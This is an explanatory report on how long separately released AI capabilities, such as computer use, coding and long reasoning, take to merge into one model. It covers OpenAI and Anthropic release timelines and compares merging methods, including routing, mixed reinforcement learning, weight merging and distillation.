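# How long separately available AI capabilities take to merge into one model

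## What does it mean for two AI capabilities to merge into one model?

AI developers often release a new ability in a separate model before they build it into the model that most of their customers use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has sold one model for programming, another for step-by-step reasoning, several for speech, and one for operating a web browser. Some of these abilities later appeared together in a single model, and others have stayed separate. The wait can range from none to more than a year, and much of that variation comes from what people mean by "one model".

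Forecasters care how long capabilities take to merge because many predictions about general AI require one system to do everything. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, asks for a "unified" system. Someone who expects every separate ability to exist by a given year still has to add the time it takes to combine them in one model.

### Models, weights and kinds of model

A chatbot is a product, such as an app or a website. The model is the part that produces the replies. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and computes a response. The numbers inside that function are its weights. Training sets the weights by running through a very large number of examples and adjusting them until the outputs improve. Two models with different weights are different models, even if they share a name. A model's speed can change while its weights stay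 the same. In February 2026, OpenAI made two of its models run about 40 percent faster, and OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the weights did not change. The *Changelog* is a dated list of changes to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model.

In this report, a capability is a kind of task that a model does well enough for its developer to offer the model for that task. A specialist model is one that a developer trains and releases mainly for one capability. For example, OpenAI launched gpt-5-codex in September 2025 as a "special-purpose model" for its programming tool, Codex. A general model is a developer's main model, which it offers for most kinds of work.

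A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 series, from late 2024, is an early example. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers count it in tokens, units of a few characters, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements* (2026) explains. GPT-5.4, a general model that OpenAI released in March 2026, accepts up to 1 million tokens through the API. A model can accept a long input without using it well. Graphwalks tests whether a model can trace paths through a network written out in the prompt. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 93.0 percent on this test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 21.4 percent with inputs between 256,000 and 1 million tokens.

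### Five senses of "merged"

A company that announces it has combined two capabilities may mean any of the following, listed from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. One product: users find both capabilities in the same app, whatever models do the work.
2. A router: one name covers several models, and a component sends each request to one of them, as with GPT-5 in ChatGPT.
3. One set of weights: the same model has both capabilities.
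4. Parity: that model also does as well on each capability as the best specialist from the same developer and period.
5. Joint use: the model can bring both capabilities to bear on a single task.

From here on, "merger" without qualification means that the capabilities share one set of weights. This is the weakest sense in which the model itself has changed, rather than the packaging around it, and it can usually be dated from developers' announcements. Parity is arguably the more interesting threshold, but establishing it requires a side-by-side test of the merged model and the specialist, which developers publish only sometimes. This report gives parity figures where somebody has measured them.

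A single launch can merge one pair of capabilities into one model while only putting another pair in the same app. In July 2025 OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT's menu. It drew on two earlier tools: Operator, which could scroll, click and type on websites, and deep research, which gathered information and wrote long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes new capabilities "within one model", and in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI describes a new model from the same family as its reasoning model o3. So by OpenAI's account, browser control and long research merged. Browser control and everyday chat only shared an app, since a user who wanted the browser had to switch modes and hand the job to a separate model.

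Model names are a poor guide to whether capabilities have merged into one model. The GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, so the GPT-5 brand covers at least two sets of weights. Capabilities can also differ within a family. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini can operate a computer, but GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the family, does not support this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the weights of the models in question, so outsiders have to take the developer's word that one name stands for one model.

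Even with benchmark scores, it can be hard to judge whether a merged model has reached parity with a specialist. OpenAI presents GPT-5.4 as incorporating the coding strengths of GPT-5.3-Codex, the programming specialist it had released just before. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, GPT-5.4 scores 57.7 percent and the specialist 56.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, the specialist leads by 77.3 percent to 75.1. By a strict standard, GPT-5.4 fell short of parity in coding at release. "About level" seems fairer because the gaps are only a point or two, but the answer depends on which test is used.

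Joint use matters because some tasks need both capabilities at once. Before agent mode, Operator could not write a detailed report, and deep research could not reach pages behind a login. Offering both in a menu would have done little for someone who needed a report on material behind a login. More recently, an experimental add-on for Codex lets GPT-5.4 test an app by operating it on screen while still writing its code. A model could use two capabilities together and still be worse than the specialists at each one, so the five senses of merging are only roughly ordered.

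### When the clock starts and stops

The merge interval is the time from the day both capabilities were publicly available separately to the day of the merger. The clock starts with the later arrival of the two, because before that day there was nothing to merge. For a single developer *d*, which released capability A on date *A*, capability B on date *B*, and one model with both on date *M*, the same-developer interval is

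$$I_d = M_d - \max(A_d, B_d)$$

The first-anywhere interval ignores who made what. It runs from the day the later capability first appeared at any company to the day any company first released a model with both:

$$I = \min_d M_d - \max(\min_d A_d,\ \min_d B_d)$$

The first-anywhere and same-developer intervals can differ. Suppose one company releases a coding model in January, a second releases a long-context model in March, and a third releases a model with both capabilities in June. The first-anywhere interval is three months, from March to June, but no company has a same-developer interval longer than zero. The first-anywhere interval is useful for forecasting when any system will have both capabilities. The same-developer interval is better evidence of how hard a merger is, or how much a company wants it, because the company already has both capabilities.

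Some capabilities first appear in a general model, so *M* and *B* fall on the same day and the interval is zero. These zeros have to stay visible, because an average over only the capabilities that first appeared in a separate model would make mergers look slower than they are for new capabilities as a whole. One could still argue for leaving them out, since capabilities that were never apart have not, strictly speaking, merged.

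This report counts a preview (or "beta") as publicly available if an ordinary customer could get access by signing up or paying. Companies often begin with a preview, an early version that they label unfinished and may restrict to some customers. General release comes later, with fuller support. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page warns that the company may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and advises against relying on one for critical work. The intervals here count previews at both the start and the end. Using general release dates instead would also be defensible, and it changes the answer considerably for computer use.

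### Computer use at Anthropic and OpenAI

Computer use means operating a computer through its screen, as a person does. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot, reasons about the next step, and clicks, scrolls or types. A new screenshot shows the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or the model needs something from the user.

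Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced computer use on 22 October 2024 as a public beta in the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model that also wrote code and answered questions. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an outside record kept at MIT, gives the same date and underlying model. Anthropic had no separate computer-use model to merge, so its interval is zero. The company also described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. If that is right, the first-anywhere interval is also zero.

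OpenAI took the longer route, first releasing computer use through separate models. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a research preview of Operator for US Pro subscribers on 23 January 2025. Operator ran on a new model, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. On 11 March 2025, OpenAI added a separate model, computer-use-preview, to the API. Only select developers in the higher usage tiers could use it, according to *New tools for building agents*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. ChatGPT gained agent mode on 17 July 2025. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI called its first general-purpose model with native computer use, followed on 5 March 2026, the date given in the changelog and in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported the launch the same day in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful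 model for enterprise work*.

Those dates yield five different intervals for what sounds like one event. The day counts are simple subtraction; neither company has published such figures.

| What the clock measures | Start | Stop | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one set of weights | 22 Oct 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | 0 days |
| OpenAI, one product | 23 Jan 2025 | 17 Jul 2025 | 175 days |
| OpenAI, one set of weights | 23 Jan 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | 406 days (about 13 months) |
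| OpenAI, one set of weights, API models only | 11 Mar 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | 359 days |
| OpenAI, one set of weights, previews excluded | 17 Jul 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | 231 days |

By the main definition, the same-developer interval at OpenAI is 406 days. The product-level figure of 175 days makes the company look somewhat faster than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* reports that computer use in agent mode had been unreliable and that few people used it. After the merger, the specialist model, computer-use-preview, became redundant. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post relaying an email from OpenAI, gives its shutdown date as 23 July 2026.

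Anthropic's zero has its own weakness, because the computer use it counts worked poorly. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on full operating systems, people complete 72.4 percent of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, completed 14.9 percent working from screenshots alone, and 22.0 percent with more steps allowed. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Three months later, OpenAI's separate CUA model reached 38.1 percent. If computer use counted as a capability only at human-level performance, Anthropic's lead would disappear.

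Anthropic may have taken its route partly because Claude picked up the skill with little training once the approach worked. In a companion post, Anthropic says that it trained Claude on a few pieces of simple software, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the model generalised from them faster than its researchers expected. The post also mentions much trial and error beforehand. This is one developer's account of its own model, and it does not show that OpenAI could have done the same in January 2025.

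OpenAI's stopping date is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5.2, the general model it released on 11 December 2025, scores 47.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. That is higher than the 38.1 percent CUA scored at launch, although the two versions of the test are not exactly comparable. Using GPT-5.2 as the endpoint would shorten the wait from 406 days to 322. GPT-5.3-Codex, nominally a programming specialist, scores 74.0 percent on the revised test, one point below GPT-5.4. (OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7 percent, before a change in how the model receives images.) OpenAI's other models evidently had much of the ability before the company offered a general model for it. The 406 days are best read as an upper limit on the technical wait, because an unknown part of them reflects OpenAI's decision about when to sell the result.

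## How do developers put several capabilities into one model?

The technical work needed for a merger depends on the method. A developer can put a router in front of separate models, train one model on everything together, teach one model to switch between quick and slow answers, add up the weight changes of several specialist models, or train a new model to imitate the specialists. With every method except routing, developers have to deal with interference, which is the loss of one capability caused by training the same weights for another.

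### Routing between separate models

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as a "unified system" made up of a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking, and a router. The router chooses between the models based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Users who reach their usage limit get a mini version of each model.

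Only the router needs new training. OpenAI trains it continuously on records of when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer and how often the responses are correct. The two models keep their own weights, so combining them can't make either lose an ability. Routing is the fastest method because a developer can offer both capabilities under one name as soon as both models exist and some component can decide which one should handle each request.

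A router can choose the wrong model. If a question looks simple but needs long reasoning, the router may send it to the fast model, which will give a poor answer when the reasoning model could have given a better one. OpenAI lets paying users select GPT-5 Thinking themselves, but that only helps those who notice the mistake.

Using extra models also adds delay and maintenance work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI gives an example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. Chatbots commonly use a small second model for tasks such as deciding whether a question needs a web search, and that model has to process the conversation again from the start. DeepSeek-AI moved these tasks into the main model, which has already processed the conversation, and no longer has to maintain a second model.

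Routing can also work on single tokens. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes an add-on called Memory Decoder, a small model trained on one scientific field that runs beside a frozen general model of 397 billion weights. Both predict the next token, and a light router chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 to blend the predictions:

$$p_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{general}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

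The average score on a biology test rose from 56.92 to 60.32 with a biology memory attached. The output is a single stream of text, but the added knowledge is stored in separate weights, so this is not a merger by the strict definition.

OpenAI presented its router as a temporary solution and said in the launch post that it planned to integrate the capabilities into a single model "in the near future". A date of August 2025 for OpenAI's merger of quick chat and long reasoning therefore refers to the router's launch, not to a single model.

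### Training one model on everything

A developer can put several capabilities into one set of weights by mixing the training data. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, usually combines prose, code and mathematics. Combining capabilities is harder later, in reinforcement learning.

In each round of mixed reinforcement learning, the model receives a batch of maths problems, programming tasks and other requests, and generates several answers to each. An automatic check scores the answers, and training then makes the better answers to each request more likely and the worse ones less likely. The whole batch changes the same weights, so developers end up with a single model and don't need a separate merging step.

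Interference arises because each weight can move only one way at a time. If the maths problems push a weight up and the chat examples push it down, the two adjustments partly cancel, or the more numerous kind of example determines the direction. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a less obvious conflict. On some tasks a model gives nearly the same answer every time, while on others its answers still vary widely, and a shared update can widen that difference. The developers therefore weaken the reward for good answers on tasks where answers are already uniform, and the penalty for bad answers on tasks where answers still vary.

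Even with this remedy, the Shanghai team trained reasoning separately from agentic work, meaning tasks that take many steps with tools, because it argues that joint training on such different tasks can cause conflicts. DeepSeek-AI went further and entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model, V3.2. Two developers of large models have moved away from mixing, but in explaining the change, neither reports a measurement of how much mixing had hurt performance.

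Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), at Apple and Duke University, did measure it in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, using four small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They trained specialists from each model by reinforcement learning, then tried several ways of getting three specialities into one model. In one setting, the specialists covered mathematics, following instructions and agentic database work. In the other, all three were agentic and overlapped more, covering household tasks in a text simulation, online shopping and database queries.

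Their measure is recovery, the share of the specialists' improvement over the base model that the combined model keeps. If $S_b$ is the score on test *b*, summed over the tests in the specialists' own domains, then

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_b \left(S_b^{\text{combined}} - S_b^{\text{base}}\right)}{\sum_b \left(S_b^{\text{best specialist}} - S_b^{\text{base}}\right)}$$

A score of zero means no better than the base model, and 100 means level with the best specialists overall. Mixed reinforcement learning recovered between 92.3 and 103.5 percent of the specialists' gains across the eight combinations of model and setting, and exceeded 100 percent in five of them. In models of this size, interference therefore removed less than a tenth of the gains, and often none. The experiment does not test whether this holds for a model hundreds of times larger with ten or more specialities.

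The practical objection to mixing may matter more for speed. Xie and colleagues point out that changing the training recipe for one domain can force the developer to retune the whole joint run, whereas separate teams can improve separate specialists in parallel. A capability that the developer plans for from the start has a merge interval of zero, but one that turns up halfway through may have to wait for the next joint run.

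### Fusing quick and slow answers

Reasoning models pose a special problem because developers are merging two ways of answering the same question. An "instruct" model replies at once, while a "thinking" model reasons first. A hybrid model has both modes in one set of weights.

Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, was an early public attempt to combine thinking and non-thinking behaviour in one model. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026), an essay by Qwen team member Junyang Lin, names three of the four stages of its training after pretraining. The team first trained the model on long worked examples to give it the habit of reasoning, then improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It then combined the two behaviours in a stage called "thinking mode fusion". Users could control how much thinking the model did.

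In July 2025 the team separated the two capabilities again, within about three months of merging them. It released its "2507" updates as separate Instruct and Thinking models, each available with 30 or 235 billion weights.

Lin attributes the difficulty mainly to the data. Customers value an instruct model for short, direct, correctly formatted replies, often in bulk jobs such as labelling or rewriting. A thinking model is useful because it uses more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. A company that wants one-word labels for a hundred thousand support messages, for example, does not need a model trained on examples that reward long deliberation. Unless developers curate the mix carefully, Lin writes, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the quick replies become less crisp, less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the team did not get everything right in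 balancing the merger against the quality of its data.

Demand also favored keeping the models separate. Many customers still wanted cheap, fast instruct models for batch work, and merging offered them no obvious benefit. Separate models also let the team work on each mode's data problems independently.

By Lin's account, Anthropic took the opposite view and argued that reasoning should be an integrated capability rather than a separate model. It introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid in which users could choose ordinary replies or extended thinking, and software developers could set a thinking budget. Lin interprets Anthropic's approach as fitting the thinking to the task. In coding, for instance, thinking should help the model navigate a project, plan changes and recover from errors, and a longer chain of thought isn't better in itself. He also lists GLM-4.5, from another Chinese developer,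 and DeepSeek's V3.1 as hybrids.

Lin still thinks that unifying the modes was the right idea, and he calls Anthropic's direction a useful corrective, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. He objects to models that hold both modes but behave like "two awkwardly stitched personalities". He would count a merger as successful if the model offered a smooth range of effort and ideally chose the right amount by itself. Several other developers shipped hybrids, which suggests that the conflict between the modes is manageable. Lin's essay is good evidence of why one team separated the modes, but he gives no scores for the hybrid against the separated models, so it is weak evidence of how much the fusion had reduced quality. He also does not discuss whether later generations of Qwen kept the split.

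*DeepSeek-V4* shows one way around the data problem. It offers three levels of effort: no thinking, high and maximum. DeepSeek-AI trained specialists for the different levels, with different penalties for length during reinforcement learning, and marked the modes with different response formats. It brought the specialists together only at the end, by the distillation method described below. (The maximum level also relies on an added instruction that tells the model to be thorough, so part of that mode is a prompt.)

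Fusion is attractive for its speed because it adds a stage to an existing reasoning model. The slow part is finding a data mix that leaves both modes good enough to sell. Qwen's example also shows that a merger date can mark the start of a short experiment.

### Adding up weight changes

Merging can also happen without any further training. Suppose that a developer starts from a base model with weights $\theta_0$ and trains copies of it into specialists with weights $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on. The task vector of specialist *k* is the difference between its weights and the base weights:

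$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$$

Each entry of the task vector records how far training moved one weight. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k c_k \tau_k$$

The coefficients $c_k$ set how much each specialist contributes. This method is called task arithmetic. Computing the new weights takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing good coefficients takes longer because the developer has to test each candidate.

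Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, show where the damage comes from. Take one layer of the network, which multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights. After adding a maths specialist's change and a code specialist's change in full, the layer computes

$$W_{\text{merged}}\,x = W_0 x + \Delta_{\text{maths}}\,x + \Delta_{\text{code}}\,x$$

When *x* comes from a maths problem, the maths specialist would have produced only the first two terms, so the third is an error. This error is harmless if the code change has no effect on maths inputs, and does more damage the more the two kinds of input overlap. The researchers prove that if the two kinds of input have no directions in common, a suitably fitted layer can reproduce both specialists exactly.

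A popular refinement, TIES, tries to remove the clashes before adding:

1. Trim: in each task vector, set the smallest changes to zero.
2. Sign: for each weight, choose up or down as the common direction, and discard changes that go the other way.
3. Merge: average the changes that remain, scale the result and add it to the base weights. A weight with no changes left keeps its base value.

Suppose three specialists changed the same weight by +5, +1 and −2, and the common direction is up. TIES discards the −2 and averages the other two to get +3. Plain addition, with every coefficient at 1, would give +4.

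In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the share of the specialists' gains that survived merging varied with model size and with how much the specialists overlapped. The best weight merge recovered 99.0 percent of the gains for the model with 8 billion weights and 87.3 percent for the one with 1.7 billion, averaged over the two settings. Across the four models, merging recovered 96.6 percent when the specialists covered different domains and 87.9 percent when all three were agentic, which fits the shared-inputs explanation. The lowest single result was 77.6 percent.

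Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, report much worse results from merging a reasoning model with a model fine-tuned for safety, both from the Qwen2.5-7B family. The reasoning model scored 87.23 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Merging with task arithmetic reduced that to 62.17 percent, and merging with TIES reduced it to 0.83 percent, which means the merged model had stopped producing usable answers. The task-arithmetic merge also lost most of the safety gain. It scored 0.40 on HarmBench, where a lower score is safer, compared with 0.46 for the reasoning model and 0.08 for the safety model.

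The researchers suspect that reasoning depends on weights that standard methods treat as unimportant. These methods usually consider a weight important if it has a large change or a large gradient (a measure of how strongly the weight affects the training error). When the researchers added to the base model only the 10% of reasoning changes with the smallest gradients, the score on GSM8K recovered to 83.18. Adding the changes with the largest gradients made the model collapse. Their method, which selects low-gradient changes for reasoning and high-gradient changes for safety, kept 86.28 on GSM8K, but its score on the harder AIME competition problems still fell from 60.00 to 33.33.

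These figures come from researchers promoting a rival to TIES, and a score near zero may reflect the settings as much as the method. Xie and colleagues searched for good coefficients on validation data and picked the best merge they found. I trust their numbers more as a guide to what a careful developer can get, and I take the *ReasonAny* numbers as a warning about what can happen with less care or luck.

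Better merging without training is possible. Yang, Fan and colleagues replace simple addition with the layer that comes closest to reproducing each specialist's output on that specialist's own inputs. With equal weight on each domain *d*, the solution is essentially

$$W_\star = W_0 + \Big(\sum_d \Delta_d G_d\Big)\Big(\sum_d G_d\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $G_d$ summarises which inputs the layer receives when specialist *d* runs, and how often. To measure it, the researchers had a maths and a code specialist, both descended from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, answer 256 problems each. They kept the 175 maths answers and 92 code answers that were correct and complete. A few of the discarded maths answers repeated themselves up to the length limit. When these were included, they made up a large share of the text, and the method did no better than task arithmetic on the 2025 AIME problems.

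The merged model averaged 61.1 percent over seven maths and code tests, against 59.8 for the maths specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist. The average favours the merged model because each specialist is weak in the other's field. The merged model trailed the maths specialist on AIME 2025 (38.3 against 43.3) and the code specialist on HumanEval+ (84.1 against 86.0). Merging took a few GPU-hours per specialist (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI processor). If two specialists already exist, developers can combine most of both capabilities in one model in an afternoon, although matching each specialist in its own field may take longer.

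### Distilling specialists into one model

Distillation trains a "student" model to match the outputs of one or more "teachers". In the simplest version, the teachers generate answers and the student trains on them. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teachers score them token by token. The student can then learn what to do after its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teachers' answers.

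The training of DeepSeek-V4 after pretraining, as DeepSeek-AI describes it, goes as follows:

1. Take the pretrained base model and train a copy for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic work or following instructions. Each copy first learns from good examples in its domain.
2. Improve each copy by reinforcement learning, with rewards suited to its domain. The result is a set of specialists.
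3. Have a student model generate its own answers to tasks from the various domains.
4. Run the specialists on the student's text to get the probabilities that they would have given to each possible next token.
5. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to theirs, and repeat.

More than ten teachers contribute to a single student. The quantity that training tries to make small is

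$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

In this formula $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist *i*, and $w_i$ is the importance that the developer gives to that specialist. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At a single point *s* in the text, with *v* running over every token that could come next, it is

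$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_{E_i}(v \mid s)}$$

If only two tokens were possible, and the student gave each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be about 0.51. It falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. The divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so the largest penalties fall on tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL. Training with it does more to stop the student from producing tokens the teacher rarely would than to make it copy every alternative the teacher might have used.

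The formula sums over all the teachers, but a coding teacher is little help with a geometry proof. DeepSeek-AI says it wants the student to learn from whichever specialist fits the task. The company compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because estimates based only on the token the student generated are noisy and often make training unstable. To make this practical, it stores a compact intermediate result from each teacher and recomputes the full list of probabilities when needed.

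DeepSeek-AI claims that this largely avoids the losses common in weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning. Its description of the method includes no comparison to support the claim and no scores for the specialists, so readers cannot check whether the combined model matches them.

Other developers use fewer specialists. For *Intern-S2-Preview*, the Shanghai team trained only two, one for reasoning and one for agentic work, from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Its early tests suggested that using many narrow teachers would add a lot of overhead and little benefit. Before the main distillation, the team briefly trained the student on good answers from both specialists so that its text would more closely resemble theirs. The team then assigned each task to one teacher according to the task's domain.

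Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine weight merging with distillation in *Mint-Agent*. They trained one specialist to reason about financial documents and another to carry out long financial research, merged the two with TIES, and used the merged model as the student. Their results for a 9-billion-weight model show the effect of each step. The first row gives the score of the specialist trained for that kind of test.

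| Model | FinanceBench | BizFinBench | FinanceAgentBench v1.1 | FinSearchComp T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 88.00 | 53.86 | 66.21 | 72.15 |
| After TIES | 88.67 | 50.00 | 64.00 | 66.67 |
| After distillation | 90.00 | 53.86 | 68.00 | 69.86 |

Merging with TIES lowered scores on three of the four tests, and distillation recovered the full loss on two of those three. On FinSearchComp T2, a financial search test, the final model still trailed the specialist by 2.3 points. Some of the differences are small, and FinanceAgentBench v1.1 had only 50 tasks, so one task is worth two points. Wang and colleagues did not try starting distillation from a student that had skipped TIES, so it is unclear whether the weight merge helped.

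### How the methods compare

On-policy distillation has become popular. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the large models that use it, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the Chinese model Step 3.5 Flash train on the teachers' answers. They tested whether the benefits of on-policy distillation justify the resources it requires. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each distillation method, and repeated each training run three times with different random seeds.

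The table covers all eight combinations of model and setting. The averages in the first column are simple means of the recovery figures that Xie and colleagues report. The last column shows how much scores changed on tests outside the specialists' domains.

| Method | Mean recovery (%) | Lowest recovery (%) | Change outside the domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 92.3 | −1.1 |
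| Weight merging, best version | 92.3 | 77.6 | −2.7 |
| Training on teachers' answers | 97.0 | 94.7 | −3.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4 | 95.9 | −2.5 |

The two kinds of distillation perform almost equally well on the specialists' own tasks. On-policy distillation does slightly less damage elsewhere, though not in every case, but it takes much more computing time. On the 8-billion-weight model in the mixed setting, it used 383 GPU-hours, against 26 for training on the teachers' answers. On the researchers' eight processors, that is about two days against a little over three hours. In the all-agentic setting, it used 23 times as many GPU-hours. Most of the on-policy time went on generating the student's answers. These figures exclude the one-time work of producing the teachers' answers, so the gap is somewhat smaller for a developer who trains only once.

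Earlier studies found a clear advantage for on-policy distillation, which Xie and colleagues attribute to weak baselines. They reran four published comparisons, tuning both methods and training the simpler one only on teachers' successful answers. The gap shrank in all four. In Open-MOPD, the only one of the four with several specialists from a common base, on-policy distillation originally scored 31.2 against the simpler method's 25.7. After the changes, the scores were 32.6 and 32.1. A weakness is that in three of the four reruns they tuned the methods on the same tests they used to report results, although their main experiment kept separate data for tuning.

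The result weakens the claim that large models need on-policy distillation, at least until somebody runs the same comparison at large scale. It also weakens the idea that combining capabilities is inherently slow, because every method in the table finished within days on modest hardware once the specialists were available. Frontier developers work with bigger models, longer tasks and more specialists, but they also have far more processors. If merge intervals run to many months, the more likely causes are training the specialists, preparing data, testing the merged model and deciding when to release it.

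### Why a shared base model makes merging easier

Weight merging depends on the models sharing a common base. A task vector is a list of changes to particular weights, and it makes sense only relative to the weights it started from. Two models with different architectures may not have the same number of weights. If two models have the same architecture but were trained from different starting points, weights in the same position can serve different functions, so adding the changes would combine unrelated changes.

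Distillation is more flexible because the student needs only the teacher's outputs, but it still works best within a model family. When two models share a token vocabulary, their probabilities can be compared one token at a time. In an earlier training stage, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to correct a student built on Qwen. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the team first had to match up the corresponding stretches of text.

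A teacher's probabilities also become unreliable when the student's text looks unlike anything the teacher would produce. *Intern-S2-Preview*'s two teachers came from the same checkpoint as the student, and its developers credit this and the brief warm-up for keeping training stable with only one number per token from the teacher. DeepSeek-AI rejected that shortcut as too unstable, even though its specialists also shared a base, so a shared starting point probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

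Xie and colleagues provide a rough test by giving their smallest model teachers from outside its base. On-policy distillation recovered 96.8 percent of the gains in the all-agentic setting when the specialists shared the student's size and origin, but 73.3 percent when they were trained from the 8-billion-weight model. Training on the larger teachers' answers recovered 99.3 percent, but scores outside the specialists' domains fell by 14.8 points, compared with 5.4 for teachers of the student's size. The larger teachers differed in both size and origin, and recovery is measured relative to each set of teachers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from origin.

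Capabilities are therefore easier to merge within one company. A developer that trains its specialists from a common base can combine them by any of these methods. It cannot do the same with a rival's specialist if the rival keeps its weights private, and may have to build the missing capability itself first. A new base model also makes old task vectors useless. The developer then has to retrain its specialists or use the old ones as teachers, though they are less closely related to the new model. A merger that would have taken days on the old base can therefore take much longer on the new one.

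## What did earlier machine learning show about combining abilities?

Researchers tried to build systems with several abilities long before companies sold separate models for coding or reasoning. Forecasters can draw on a long, well-documented record of these attempts, but some of the most famous examples did not combine abilities in one set of weights. The dates below give the month of the original paper, or of the product release where that matters more. Companies sometimes announce a system before publishing its paper, so an interval may be off by a month or two.

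### Games: one algorithm, many networks

In January 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from records of past games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. In December 2017, 23 months after AlphaGo, DeepMind extended this self-play method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero. MuZero added 57 Atari video games in November 2019, another 23 months later.

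Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position *s* and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of how the game will end, *v*:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

AlphaZero uses both outputs to search through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, so that *p* better matches the moves the search ranked highest and *v* better matches the game's actual result.

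In this formula, *f* stands for the design of the network. Silver and colleagues kept the design and nearly all the settings the same for Go, chess and shogi, but they trained a separate copy on each game alone, starting from random weights. They ended up with one algorithm and three different values of θ.

Each copy of AlphaZero was very strong. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 against an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is fair for the algorithm, but no single trained network could play all three games.

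MuZero was even more general than AlphaZero because it learned its own model of what follows from a move instead of being given each game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best method in 42 of the 57 Atari games. The paper lists 1,016 of Google's AI processors for each board game and 40 for each Atari game, which implies a separate training run for each game. A later DeepMind paper, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), confirms that methods of this kind use different weights for each task, so the 60 games would have required 60 sets of weights.

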